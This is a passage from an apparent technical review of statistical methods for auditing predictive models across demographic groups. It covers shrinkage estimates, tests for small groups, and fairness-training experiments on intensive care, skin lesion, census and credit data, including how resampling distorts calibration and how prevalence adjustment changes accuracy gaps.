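Here τ² is the true variance between groups, σ² is the variance between individuals within a group, and n is the group's size. Suppose true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points around an average of 80%, and a group of 50 has an observed accuracy of 70%. The weight on that group's own data is 0.44, and the estimate is 75.6%. A group of 5,000 with the same observed accuracy gets a weight of 0.99 and an estimate of 70.1%. Over many groups of 50, this method reduces the typical error from 5.7 to 3.7 points.

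SureMap refines the idea for overlapping characteristics. For example, it models the risk for older women as the sum of an overall level, an effect of sex, an effect of age and a remainder specific to older women, so data on younger women and older men help to estimate it. SureMap sets the strength of each effect using Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a 1981 formula that estimates a method's error without needing the true answer. The method can estimate any average loss, including error rates and Brier scores.

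In tests on speech recognition and tabular data, SureMap was always competitive with strong alternatives and clearly better in some settings with several characteristics. The older James–Stein estimator moves every group's result by the same proportion toward a default value, which Khodak and colleagues typically set to zero. When data were scarce, it often did worse than giving all groups the overall average. Khodak and colleagues also let several organizations that use the same model share summary statistics but not individual records. Adding data from just one other organization improved the estimates.

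*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) fits a regression to the results of all groups together. In its evaluation, the estimates were reliable even for groups of fewer than 25 people.

Sharing information between groups biases the estimates for unusual groups. If the model's true accuracy in the group of 50 were 60%, the weighted average would have an expected value of 71%. This would overstate the model's accuracy by 11 points for the kind of group that an audit is mainly meant to find.

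Weighted estimates are also poor measures of the overall gap. In the same example, the true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points. With groups of 50, the standard deviation would be about 7.5 points for the observed accuracies, because sampling error exaggerates the disparity, and about 3.3 points for the weighted estimates, because moving groups toward the average hides part of it. It makes sense to use weighted estimates to judge particular groups and the corrected variance to describe how much groups differ.

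### Dropping small groups and testing them instead

Many analysts set a minimum group size. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026), which searches clinical data for groups for which a model performs poorly, found 50 patients to be a practical minimum. Petersen and colleagues used a minimum of 100 in one case study and 2,000 in the other. Some analysts instead combine small groups into a category such as "other", whose members may have little in common.

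A minimum group size prevents meaningless estimates but removes some people from the audit. Lum and colleagues object that this may further marginalize already marginalized groups. The number of people affected can be large, because groups shrink quickly as characteristics are combined. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2,592 groups from combining three yes-or-no characteristics, one with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities.

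One existing alternative keeps small groups but multiplies each group's gap by its share of the population. Himmelreich and colleagues argue that this lowers the standard for minorities. If the weighted gap may be at most 0.01, a model passes even with a gap of 100 percentage points for a group that makes up less than 1% of the population. The rule also discourages developers from collecting more data on a badly served group, because adding people from that group increases the group's share, and the model may then fail a test it previously passed.

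They propose asking whether the model is good enough for every group instead of whether it is equally good. For each group, calculate

lower limit = A − 1.64 × √( A(1 − A)/n )

upper limit = A + 1.64 × √( A(1 − A)/n )

The optimist's test treats the model as adequate until the data show otherwise, so its result is the lowest of the groups' upper limits. The pessimist's test treats the model as inadequate until the data show otherwise, so its result is the lowest of the lower limits. In the readmission example, group C determines both results. Accuracy could be as high as 71% in every group by the optimist's test, but the pessimist's test guarantees only 49%. The range is wide because it is based on only 50 patients, and a developer can narrow it by testing more.

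The choice between the two tests depends on who should bear the consequences of missing data. Under the optimist's test, a developer benefits from knowing little about a group, since a small sample can rarely prove that a model is inadequate. The pessimist's test lets a tiny group determine the result for the whole model. In a German credit dataset, the model's result under this test was 12% because of two young men. For a medical device or a court, the pessimist's test seems the better default because it gives the developer a reason to collect the missing data.

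Himmelreich and colleagues checked these incentives on 18 public datasets by training models with between 10% and 100% of the people in the group that determined the result. Both results tended to rise as they added data, although they had expected that the optimist's might fall. This is weak evidence because they measured accuracy on everyone in the group, including the people used for training. Adding those people's records could therefore raise the result without making the model better for anyone new. The formula also fails for the smallest groups. A group of one correctly classified person has an accuracy of 100% and a standard error of zero, so it passes the pessimist's test at any level.

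Testing many groups creates false alarms. If the model were equally good for everyone, 2,592 separate tests at a 5% significance level would produce about 130 false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which controls false alarms but makes real gaps harder to detect. Himmelreich and colleagues leave open how to treat overlapping groups. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) looks for groups of patients on whom different models disagree. It recommends that audits report their statistical power and any correction for multiple tests, as well as the estimates.

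The *meval* toolbox reduces the number of tests by comparing each group only with people who differ from it on every characteristic. For example, it compares women under 25 with people who are neither women nor under 25. It then applies a less strict version of the Bonferroni correction. In a study of skin lesion images, several accuracy gaps remained significant after the correction, but no AUROC differences did. The accuracy gaps mostly followed the share of malignant lesions in each group, so they were unlikely to be due to chance, but they were not good evidence that the model worked worse for some patients.

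## Training experiments on benchmark datasets

Two papers by Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, from 2019 and 2020, report both accuracy gaps and Brier score gaps between groups for models trained on real data. The gaps varied greatly with the training method and just as much with how groups were defined, so the main results are easy to misread.

The experiments compare three main ways of training. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over everyone, so large groups have the most influence. Balanced sampling draws cases from every group equally often. The Pareto-fair method, which Martinez and colleagues proposed in 2019, aims for the smallest gap in risk between groups on the Pareto front. It trains a model, measures each group's risk on separate validation data, raises the penalty on the group with the highest risk and retrains the model. In 2020, Martinez and colleagues changed the goal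 to minimizing the highest group risk and called the result minimax Pareto fair. None of these methods requires knowing a person's group once the model is in use.

They also tested four older methods, named here after their first authors. Zafar's method limits the covariance between group membership and the model's decision boundary. Kamishima's adds a fairness penalty to the loss. Feldman's alters the features so that each has the same distribution in every group. Hardt's adjusts a finished model by overriding some of its decisions at random, at rates that depend on the person's group, so it requires group membership as an input.

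### Deaths in intensive care

The intensive care experiments used MIMIC-III, a database of patients at the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. A neural network, trained with the Brier score as its loss, predicted death from the 10,000 most frequent words in clinical notes. Martinez and colleagues divided patients into eight groups by outcome, age (under or over 55) and race (white or non-white).

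Accuracy is therefore specificity in the groups that survived and sensitivity in the groups that died. The table gives the 2019 accuracies in percent.

| Group | Share of patients | Ordinary training | Balanced sampling | Pareto-fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survived, under 55, non-white | 5.7 | 99.1 | 86.3 | 83.4 |
| Survived, under 55, white | 13.3 | 98.8 | 86.3 | 83.2 |
| Survived, over 55, non-white | 12.9 | 97.5 | 76.5 | 71.4 |
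| Survived, over 55, white | 56.7 | 97.9 | 79.0 | 74.6 |
| Died, under 55, non-white | 0.4 | 23.4 | 76.1 | 78.6 |
| Died, under 55, white | 0.9 | 32.6 | 80.1 | 83.3 |
| Died, over 55, non-white | 1.8 | 21.4 | 66.9 | 73.3 |
| Died, over 55, white | 8.3 | 23.4 | 67.4 | 72.5 |
| All patients | 100 | 89.5 | 78.9 | 75.7 |
| Max-min gap | | 81.1 | 22.5 | 17.1 |

The ordinary model looks accurate because few patients died. Predicting survival for everyone would have been right for 88.6% of patients, only a point less. The other two methods shrank the gap by predicting death far more often. Per 1,000 patients, of whom 114 died, the table implies these results:

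| | Deaths the model flags | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 27 | 17 |
| Balanced sampling | 78 | 175 |
| Pareto-fair | 84 | 213 |

Most of the improvement in sensitivity came from balanced sampling. Compared with balanced sampling, the Pareto-fair method correctly predicted 6 more deaths and raised 37 more false alarms. A hospital might well accept about six extra false alarms for each extra death predicted, but the gap between groups doesn't help it decide whether to.

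The Brier scores followed the same pattern in the 2020 experiments, which repeated the work on five random splits of the data. The max-min gap in the summed Brier score fell from 1.03 under ordinary training to 0.25 with balanced sampling and 0.17 with the minimax method. However, the Brier score over all patients got worse, rising from 0.16 to 0.28 with balanced sampling and 0.32 with the minimax method.

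The older methods did poorly on this test. In 2020, Martinez and colleagues reported accuracy gaps of 63 points for Zafar's method, 72 for Feldman's and 76 for Kamishima's. But the comparison is lopsided, because they applied Zafar's and Kamishima's methods to age and race only, then judged them on groups that were also defined by outcome. A method that treats older and younger patients alike can't be expected to close a gap between patients who lived and patients who died.

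The smallest group also adds noise. Non-white patients under 55 who died made up 0.4% of the sample, and the ordinary model's accuracy for them had a standard deviation of 9.4 points across splits. Chance would produce that much variation in a group of about 20 people.

### The same models compared by age and race alone

A hospital checking whether the model worked equally well across age groups, or for white and non-white patients, would compare those groups without also splitting them by whether the patients had died. Martinez and colleagues do not report accuracy for age and race alone, so the figures below are recalculated from the 2019 table by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of patients. The shares are rounded, so the results could be off by a few tenths of a point.

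| | Always predict survival | Ordinary training | Balanced sampling | Pareto-fair | Pareto-fair plus Hardt's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 55, non-white | 93.4 | 94.1 | 85.6 | 83.1 | 71.8 |
| Under 55, white | 93.7 | 94.6 | 85.9 | 83.2 | 71.9 |
| Over 55, non-white | 87.8 | 88.2 | 75.3 | 71.6 | 71.3 |
| Over 55, white | 87.2 | 88.4 | 77.5 | 74.3 | 72.1 |
| Max-min gap | 6.4 | 6.4 | 10.6 | 11.6 | 0.9 |

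The Pareto-fair model had a much smaller gap than the ordinary model with eight groups, but its gap is nearly twice the ordinary model's with four. Neither model's predictions changed between the two comparisons.

With eight groups, the gap mostly compares survivors with patients who died, so it shrinks when sensitivity and specificity get closer. With four groups, accuracy mostly reflects specificity because most patients in every group survived. The ordinary model rarely predicts death, so it is right about nearly all survivors, young or old. The other models predict death much more often, and more of their false predictions of death are for older patients.

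The three-part split of the accuracy gap differs between the ordinary and Pareto-fair models. White patients under 55, of whom 6% died, and non-white patients over 55, of whom 12% died, have the highest and lowest accuracy under all three training methods. For the ordinary model, prevalence accounts for 4.2 of the 6.4 points between them, sensitivity for 1.0 and specificity for 1.2. For the Pareto-fair model, prevalence accounts for almost nothing, sensitivity for 0.9 points and specificity for 10.7.

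A rule that ignores all information about the patient has a gap the same size as the ordinary model's, so the ordinary model's small gap is no achievement. The Pareto-fair model's larger gap reflects a real difference in false alarms. It wrongly flags 29% of surviving non-white patients over 55, compared with 17% of surviving white patients under 55.

It is more useful to compare sensitivity and specificity separately across the four groups of age and race:

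| Max-min gap across age and race, in points | Ordinary training | Balanced sampling | Pareto-fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 11.2 | 13.2 | 10.8 |
| Specificity | 1.6 | 9.8 | 12.0 |

Sensitivity rose a great deal for everyone, but the differences in sensitivity between these groups hardly changed. Differences in specificity grew.

Hardt's method nearly removes the accuracy gap, but it does so by leveling down. Compared with the Pareto-fair model alone, accuracy falls by more than 11 points for patients under 55 and slightly for patients over 55.

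Martinez and colleagues included the outcome because the ordinary model performed very badly on patients who died, and requiring similar risk for both outcomes is one way to deal with class imbalance. That is a sensible aim for a model meant to find patients in danger. But the resulting gap mainly measures how much the model's performance differs between the two outcomes, so it is not evidence about age or race.

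### What balanced sampling does to probabilities

Four of the eight groups contain only patients who died, so sampling the groups equally means that half of the training cases are deaths. A model trained on such data learns probabilities for a population with a 50% death rate, when the true rate was 11.4%.

The size of the distortion follows from a formula in the 2020 paper for the case where the groups are the outcomes. If π is the true prevalence and p is a patient's true probability, a model trained on equal numbers of both outcomes will aim for

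p′ = (p/π) / [ p/π + (1 − p)/(1 − π) ]

Balancing deaths and survivors in the training data multiplies the predicted odds of death by (1 − π)/π, where π is the share of patients who die. This factor is 7.8 when 11.4% of patients die, so a true risk of 5% becomes 29%, 11.4% becomes 50%, and 30% becomes 77%. The order of the patients doesn't change, so a threshold of 50% on the new probabilities is the same as 11.4% on the old ones. A hospital could therefore get a similar trade between missed deaths and false alarms by lowering the threshold of the ordinary model. Neither paper tested that option for intensive care, where the formula is only approximate because the sampling also balanced age and race.

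Balanced sampling and the minimax method produce less accurate probabilities than a forecast of 11.4% for every patient. That constant forecast would have a Brier score of 0.20 in the summed form. The ordinary model scores better (0.16), but balanced sampling (0.28) and the minimax method (0.32) score worse.

When the features contain no information, a small Brier gap between survivors and those who died requires dishonest forecasts. The honest forecast, an 11.4% risk of death for everyone, gives a summed score of 0.03 among survivors and 1.57 among those who died. The only constant forecast that equalizes the two is 50%, which scores 0.50 for both. The Brier score rewards honest forecasts over a whole population, but equalizing it between people who have the outcome and people who don't removes that incentive.

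Research on class imbalance supports this account. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews research on SMOTE, which creates artificial cases of the rarer outcome by interpolating between real ones. It describes a 2022 study by van den Goorbergh and colleagues, who found that logistic regression models trained with SMOTE or simpler kinds of resampling strongly overestimated the probability of the rarer outcome. Resampling did not improve the AUROC, and moving the threshold improved the balance between sensitivity and specificity at least as much.

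In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. They trained models on the original data and on data resampled to equal numbers of each outcome, by copying rare cases, discarding common ones or using SMOTE. They tested every model on data with the original mix of outcomes. The typical change in AUROC after resampling was between −0.01 and −0.002, while the binary Brier score worsened, rising by 0.029 to 0.080.

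One of their datasets, which is similar to the one in the MIMIC experiment, records whether intensive care patients died within 48 hours, and 4.6% did. Discarding common cases barely changed the AUROC (0.88 instead of 0.89) but raised the Brier score from 0.034 to 0.155. Copying rare cases raised it only to 0.037. In a dataset of sepsis patients, of whom 7.4% died, all three kinds of resampling left the AUROC at 0.70 but raised the Brier score from 0.067 to about 0.225, close to the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% for everybody would score.

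Andersen and colleagues found exceptions. Discarding cases with the more common outcome improved the AUROC for low blood sugar in intensive care from 0.88 to 0.91, though the Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118. For deaths from heart disease, SMOTE gave a better Brier score than the original data, but the model trained on the original data was already badly calibrated. They only tested resampling to equal numbers of each outcome, so milder resampling might do less damage.

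They did not compare groups of patients, but the expected effect follows from the formula. In the earlier example of two equally large groups with prevalences of 5% and 30%, forecasting each group's prevalence gave a binary Brier gap of 0.16. After training on equal numbers of each outcome, the forecasts become 20% and 67%, and the gap grows to 0.28. Resampling by outcome can therefore widen a Brier gap between demographic groups while leaving every group's AUROC unchanged.

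Analysts can sometimes undo the distortion by dividing the odds by the same factor. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) tested this correction with tree-based models on five datasets. It worked for models trained after discarding common cases but failed for SMOTE, which also changes what the rare cases look like. Calibration worsened steadily as oversampling increased.

### Skin lesions

HAM10000 is a collection of about 10,000 magnified photographs of skin lesions in seven diagnostic categories. The groups are the diagnoses, so accuracy for each group is the share of lesions with that diagnosis that the model classifies correctly. Martinez and colleagues chose this grouping because the ordinary model showed no significant differences by age or race.

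The 2019 paper does not give the number of test images for each diagnosis. Its percentages fit the counts below, which add up to about 1,100. The Brier scores use the summed form.

| Diagnosis | Images | Accuracy: ordinary | Balanced | Pareto-fair | Brier: ordinary | Balanced | Pareto-fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common moles | about 890 | 96.0 | 90.9 | 83.5 | 0.054 | 0.128 | 0.241 |
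| Benign keratosis | 79 | 36.7 | 58.2 | 59.5 | 0.931 | 0.606 | 0.620 |
| Melanoma | 52 | 32.7 | 48.1 | 53.8 | 0.941 | 0.657 | 0.586 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 30 | 56.7 | 76.7 | 56.7 | 0.613 | 0.341 | 0.549 |
| Actinic keratosis | 27 | 3.7 | 55.6 | 51.9 | 1.289 | 0.671 | 0.741 |
| Vascular lesions | 14 | 0.0 | 85.7 | 71.4 | 1.604 | 0.246 | 0.360 |
| Dermatofibroma | 6 | 0.0 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 1.721 | 0.898 | 0.536 |
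| All images | | 83.6 | 84.8 | 78.6 | 0.234 | 0.213 | 0.308 |
| Max-min gap | | 96.0 | 57.5 | 31.7 | 1.667 | 0.769 | 0.501 |

With ordinary training, the model never recognized a dermatofibroma or a vascular lesion, and it missed two thirds of the melanomas. Balanced sampling improved its recognition of every diagnosis except common moles. Overall accuracy also rose slightly, which is unusual for such a correction.

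The Pareto-fair method narrowed the gap further, but mostly by lowering accuracy on other diagnoses. Compared with balanced sampling, it recognized two more dermatofibromas, three more melanomas and one more benign keratosis. It missed six more basal cell carcinomas, two more vascular lesions, one more actinic keratosis and about 65 more moles. Accuracy on basal cell carcinoma fell back to exactly what it had been under ordinary training.

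With balanced sampling, the gap of 57.5 points depends on six images of dermatofibroma, of which the model recognized two. If it had recognized a third, melanoma would have been the worst group and the gap would have been 43 points. The Agresti–Coull interval is about 10% to 70% for two out of six and about 30% to 90% for four out of six, so the apparent doubling of accuracy for dermatofibroma could easily be due to chance.

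The 2020 experiments are better evidence because they used five splits, with about 22 dermatofibromas in each test set. The accuracy gap was 91 points under ordinary training, 32.5 with balanced sampling and 20 with the minimax method. The ordinary model's accuracy was still only 2.6% for dermatofibroma, but for vascular lesions it was 67%, not the zero reported above. Balanced sampling did not improve the overall scores this time. The overall Brier score worsened from 0.31 to 0.41 with balanced sampling and to 0.49 with the minimax method. Ignoring the image and giving each diagnosis a probability equal to its share of the dataset would score about 0.52.

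The minimax method brought accuracy on all seven diagnoses to between 64% and 71%. Accuracy on common moles fell from 94% to 64%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad it is to send people with harmless moles for further tests, compared with missing a melanoma. Weighting every diagnosis equally is no better justified than weighting diagnoses by how common they are.

### Income and the two sexes

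Models that predict whether someone in the Adult census data earns more than $50,000 are more accurate for women than for men. Martinez and colleagues found that ordinary logistic regression, without sex as a feature, classified 92.3% of women and 80.5% of men correctly.

Most of this gap comes from the difference in prevalence. In the public data file, about 11% of women and 31% of men have a high income, so a rule that always predicts "no" is right for 89% of women and 69% of men. The rule's gap is 20 points, larger than the model's 12. The model's accuracy is 3 points higher than the rule's for women and 11 points higher for men. It makes about 30% fewer errors than the rule for women and 36% fewer for men.

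The model's Brier score, summed over both classes, was 0.116 for women and 0.268 for men, a gap of 0.152. Forecasting each sex's own prevalence would score about 0.195 for women and 0.424 for men. Relative to those baselines, the model's skill was about 0.41 for women and 0.37 for men, a small difference even though the raw score was more than twice as high for men.

Fairness training made little difference to the accuracy gap between women and men. Minimax logistic regression correctly classified 91.9% of women and 81.0% of men, which narrowed the gap by one percentage point. Balanced sampling by sex left it at 12 points. Sampling by sex does not equalize the numbers of high and low earners in the training data, so it would not be expected to produce the large shifts seen in the intensive care data.

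Hardt's method again shows how much equality between groups can reduce accuracy. Applied to ordinary logistic regression, it lowered accuracy to 74.2% for women and 78.6% for men. For women, always answering "no" would have been 15 points more accurate.

### An average gap of 8.8 points from a difference of 0.5

The German Credit dataset has 1,000 loan applicants, each labeled as a good or bad credit risk. Under ordinary training, the mean accuracy over five splits was 70.7% for women and 71.2% for men. These means differ by 0.5 points, but the table that reports them lists a "disparity" of 8.8.

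Both numbers are correct. Martinez and colleagues explain in an appendix that they computed the disparity within each split and then averaged the results. They warn that this can produce seemingly large values because the better-served group may change from split to split. If women's accuracy were 9 points higher than men's in two splits and 9 points lower in the other three, the two groups' average accuracies would differ by less than 2 points, but the average gap would be 9 points.

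The simulations of small groups showed that such averages are well above zero even when there is no true gap. Each test set had about 59 women and 141 men. If both groups had a true accuracy near 71%, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 5.6 points. The gaps for the minimax versions (5.0 and 4.4 points) and balanced sampling (5.8 points) are all close to this, so the fall from 8.8 is weak evidence that any method made the model fairer. The same definition probably explains why the reported gap for the Pareto-fair model in intensive care was 17.1 points, although its mean group accuracies were at most 12 points apart.

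Women and men also default at different rates, which the similar accuracy for the two groups does not show. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) reports defaults by 109 of 310 women (35%) and 191 of 690 men (28%). Approving everybody would therefore be correct for 65% of women and 72% of men. The ordinary model is more accurate than that rule for women but slightly less accurate for men.

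A more basic problem is that nobody can tell from the German Credit dataset which applicants were women. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), the original documentation gave the wrong meaning for several codes, including those for a field that combined sex with marital status. Corrected documentation, released in 2019, showed that the applicants' sex cannot be recovered. Researchers had used the field widely; *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) lists sex as the protected attribute in all the studies it covers. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) still derives sex from this field. The German Credit results illustrate how averaging affects a gap, but they are not evidence of how credit models treat women and men.

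### Later experiments with balancing by race

Kumar and Rose (2026), in *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness*, balanced training data by race and ethnicity but not by outcome. Their models predicted death in hospital among patients with heart failure. They trained the models on either 43,663 hospital stays from MIMIC-IV, a later database from the same hospital as MIMIC-III, or 23,566 Stanford stays from 2016 to 2019, and tested them on 37,008 Stanford stays from 2021 to 2024.

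Researchers gave smaller groups more weight, copied their records, or generated artificial patients with SMOTE or a neural network. No method consistently improved the AUROC within racial and ethnic groups, and some made it worse. Sensitivity varied with the type of model and the threshold. For logistic regression trained on MIMIC-IV, extra weight or copying raised sensitivity by up to 3 points in some groups at a threshold of 50%, but the gain disappeared when the researchers chose the threshold for accuracy.

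Very small groups explain part of this. MIMIC-IV had 45 stays by Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander patients and 29,614 by white patients, so matching the group sizes by copying means using each of the 45 records about 660 times. This gives the smaller group more influence on the model but adds no new information. In simulations, Kumar and Rose found that balancing only added noise when the same features implied the same risk in both groups. When the link between features and risk differed, giving the underrepresented group's records extra weight, copying them and using SMOTE improved the group's AUROC. Balancing can therefore work, but only if a shared model was fitting the larger group in a way that made it less accurate for the smaller one.

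The main lesson of the MIMIC-III recalculation also applies to this study. An equation from national heart failure guidelines had an accuracy of 93% to 96% in every group and a sensitivity of 0%. Between 4% and 7% of patients died, depending on the group, so the equation's accuracy was just the survival rate. The accuracy gap of about 3 points between groups therefore reflected only their different death rates.

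Work on training for the worst-served group continues with *M²FGB* (2025), which applies the minimax goal to gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested several methods for the worst-served group against standard training on electronic health records. According to Kumar and Rose's summary, the methods did not improve worst-group accuracy. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that improving on standard training may require collecting more data or making the outcome less noisy.

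## Re-analyses that equalise group size, prevalence or patient characteristics

To check whether a gap comes from who is in the groups, researchers have equalised the groups' size, prevalence or patient characteristics, such as age, and measured the gap again. A gap that disappears after such a change may still matter, because the change can hide a fault in the model.

### Equal numbers in the test set

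In *Towards Unraveling Calibration Biases in Medical Image Analysis*, Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to tell malignant from benign skin lesions in clinical photographs. They used a Brazilian collection of 2,298 images from 1,373 patients. Specialists had recorded the patient's skin tone for 1,494 of the images. Light-skinned cases outnumbered dark-skinned ones by about 20 to 1, so only around 70 of these images showed dark skin, or about 14 in a test set that holds a fifth of the data.

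Ricci Lara and colleagues split the data in 25 ways, trained a model each time and compared the results for light-skinned and dark-skinned patients. AUROC and balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) did not differ significantly between the groups, but many of the calibration measures were better for light-skinned patients. When the researchers randomly cut the light-skinned test group to the size of the dark-skinned one, the differences disappeared.

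This has two possible explanations. Small samples inflate most measures of calibration error, so the original comparison may have made the model look worse for the smaller group than it was. But discarding about 95% of the larger group makes that group's results noisier, so a real difference might no longer be statistically significant.

Two checks support the first explanation. Ricci Lara and colleagues compared the full set of light-skinned test images with a small random part of it, and most calibration measures differed significantly, although the model and the type of patient were the same. They also created a million artificial cases with known true probabilities and measured calibration on 10% to 100% of each test set. For perfectly calibrated forecasts, the expected calibration error and two related measures were clearly worse in the smaller samples. The effect faded as they made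 the forecasts more miscalibrated. Sample size therefore matters most for well-calibrated models, including those recalibrated after training.

Cutting the larger group makes the inflation equal but does not remove it. The comparison becomes fair, but both figures are still too high.

For groups too small to resample, Ricci Lara and colleagues suggest measuring how much the Brier score improves after recalibration. This improvement is close to the reliability term described earlier. Sample size had little effect on it in their artificial data. However, they fitted one recalibration curve to all patients, and very few of the images showed dark skin. If forecasts for dark-skinned patients needed a different correction, the measure could miss it.

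The skin images are weak evidence that the model was equally well calibrated for both groups, because about 14 images per test set are too few to rule out a sizeable difference. The 25 runs also reuse the same patients, so a test that treats the runs as independent overstates the evidence.

There is no reason to cut the larger group's test set to match the smaller one when measuring accuracy or the mean Brier score, because a group's average is unbiased at any size. In the earlier example of groups of 50 and 5,000 people with equal accuracy, cutting the larger group to 50 would raise the expected absolute gap from about 4.5 to 6.4 percentage points.

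### Equal numbers in the training set

A model may also work worse for a small group because it had few examples to learn from. To test this, the analyst has to cut the training set and fit a new model, because cutting the test set leaves the model unchanged. Ricci Lara and colleagues had too few images of dark skin to do this.

Tripathi, Fritz and colleagues (2020), in *(Un)fairness in Post-operative Complication Prediction Models*, studied 52,499 adults who had surgery at a hospital in St Louis between 2012 and 2016. Their models used information from before the operation to predict death within 30 days (3.5% of patients) and acute kidney injury (6.3%). White patients outnumbered Black patients by almost four to one, so the researchers cut the white group in the training data to the size of the Black group and refitted the models.

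Training on equal numbers of patients from each group did not remove the differences in error rates, and in several cases it widened them. Cutting the data to equalise the groups lowered the share of missed cases among Black patients but raised it among white patients. Results varied most for logistic regression, although one might expect flexible models to suffer more from losing data. Training a separate model for each group narrowed the differences somewhat.

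This suggests the imbalance in training data was not the main cause. It doesn't show that Black patients had enough data, because removing white patients adds no information about Black patients. A group of 10,207 Black patients with a death rate of 2.7% contains only about 280 deaths. Learning curves, like those Chen and colleagues fitted to census and book data, test more directly whether additional records would help.

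### Accuracy at a common prevalence

Accuracy depends on prevalence, as shown earlier, so measuring both groups at the same prevalence can reverse a gap. Here is an invented example.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 60% | 70% |
| Specificity | 95% | 95% |
| Prevalence | 5% | 30% |
| Accuracy at the group's own prevalence | 93.25% | 87.5% |
| Accuracy at a prevalence of 15% | 89.75% | 91.25% |

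The classifier detects a larger share of cases in group B than in group A, and its false positive rate is the same in both. Its raw accuracy is still 5.75 percentage points higher in group A because the outcome is less common there. When prevalence is set to 15% in both groups, accuracy is 1.5 points higher in group B.

Analysts can make the same adjustment with individual records by weighting them. If π is a group's own prevalence and π* is the common one, the weights are

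π* / π for each person with the outcome

(1 − π*) / (1 − π) for each person without it

In group A, each person with the outcome gets a weight of 3 and each person without it a weight of 0.89. In group B the weights are 0.5 and 1.21.

These weights make the result less certain. With 1,000 people in each group, group A has only 50 people with the outcome, and each now counts three times. The standard error of the 1.5-point lead is about 1.4 points, so its 95% interval runs from roughly −1.3 to 4.3. The raw gap of 5.75 points was statistically clear but misleading. The adjusted gap is a better comparison, but this audit would be too small to establish whether the lead is real.

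The result also depends on which common prevalence the analyst chooses. In the example, group B's lead is 10 points multiplied by the common prevalence, so it is 0.5 points at 5% and 3 points at 30%. If group B's specificity were 93%, group A would lead at any common prevalence below about 17%, and group B would lead above it. An analyst could then determine which group leads by choosing the prevalence. Reporting sensitivity and specificity, or results over a range of prevalences, avoids this.

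The same weights work for the Brier score, but the forecasts also need adjusting. When a model gives everyone their own group's prevalence as a forecast, the raw Brier gap is 0.16, as shown earlier. Weighting both groups to a prevalence of 15% narrows the gap to 0.0125, with scores of 0.1375 and 0.15. A gap remains because the forecasts of 5% and 30% no longer match the prevalence. If everyone's forecast becomes 15%, both scores are 0.1275 and the gap is zero.

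In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores and colleagues build this adjustment into accuracy. They multiply each person's predicted odds by

[π* / (1 − π*)] / [π / (1 − π)]

before applying the threshold. A patient with a forecast of 30% in a population with a prevalence of 10% would have a forecast of 79% if the prevalence were 50%. At a threshold of 50%, the model would flag this patient in the second population but not in the first.

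The method assumes label shift, meaning that prevalence differs between populations but people with the same outcome have the same distribution of features. If pneumonia is both more common and more severe at one hospital than at another, equalising prevalence does not make their patients comparable.

### Deaths in intensive care

Flores and colleagues applied the method to the public part of eICU, a database of intensive care patients in the United States. The forecasts came from APACHE IV, a standard score for the risk of dying in hospital. APACHE IV had higher accuracy and a higher AUROC for African American patients than for Caucasian patients, so an auditor using conventional methods would have concluded that it worked better for African American patients.

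Their analysis splits the accuracy gap into two parts:

1. Take the range of prevalences between the two groups' own death rates.
2. At each prevalence in that range, weight the records, adjust the forecasts and calculate both groups' accuracy.
3. Average the differences between the groups, spacing the prevalences evenly in log-odds. This is the part due to how well the model predicts.
4. Subtract that average from the raw gap. The remainder is the part due to prevalence.

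For the invented groups A and B, with decisions held fixed, group B would lead by about 1.5 points when averaged over prevalences from 5% to 30%. Group A's raw lead was 5.75 points, so the difference in prevalence contributed about 7.2 points in group A's favor.

In the eICU data, when the groups were set to the same prevalence, accuracy was lower for African American patients at every prevalence in the range. Their higher raw accuracy came entirely from the difference in death rates.

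Flores and colleagues then split the gap at equal prevalence into two parts by recalibrating the forecasts within each group. The accuracy after recalibration measures what they call sharpness, which is how well the forecasts separate patients once calibration is correct. The accuracy gained by recalibrating measures how much was lost to miscalibration. The forecasts for African American patients were sharper, which fits their higher AUROC, but badly miscalibrated. For Caucasian patients, miscalibration reduced accuracy very little. The accuracy lost to miscalibration was larger than the accuracy gained from sharpness.

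This illustrates the method well but is poor evidence about APACHE IV. About 10% of patients died and about 10% were African American, so roughly one in a hundred was an African American patient who died. Flores and colleagues warn that the public subset lacks the statistical power to support conclusions about the full database. After drawing confidence intervals in an appendix, they write that "we can't really conclude anything" from it.

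Small group sizes could have produced the pattern. In small groups, calibration tends to look worse and discrimination better than they really are, and the researchers recalibrated the forecasts on the same patients they used to evaluate them.

The appendix also reports results for the full database, where calibration was quite good. The differences between groups had the same directions as in the public subset but were much smaller, and the model's quality was similar for both groups. Prevalence accounted for most of any difference in clinical usefulness. The dramatic figures from the public subset should therefore not be cited as a finding about race.

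### Resampling and matching on patient characteristics

Because groups can differ in more than prevalence, researchers who study chest X-rays often resample the test set to balance several characteristics at once. Glocker, Jones and colleagues did this with two large public datasets in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023). Their preprint, *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021), explains that a random split gives the test set the same imbalances as the training set, which makes group differences hard to interpret. They therefore drew test images with replacement until racial groups were balanced in number, age and disease prevalence. According to *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), this reduced some of the differences in error rates.

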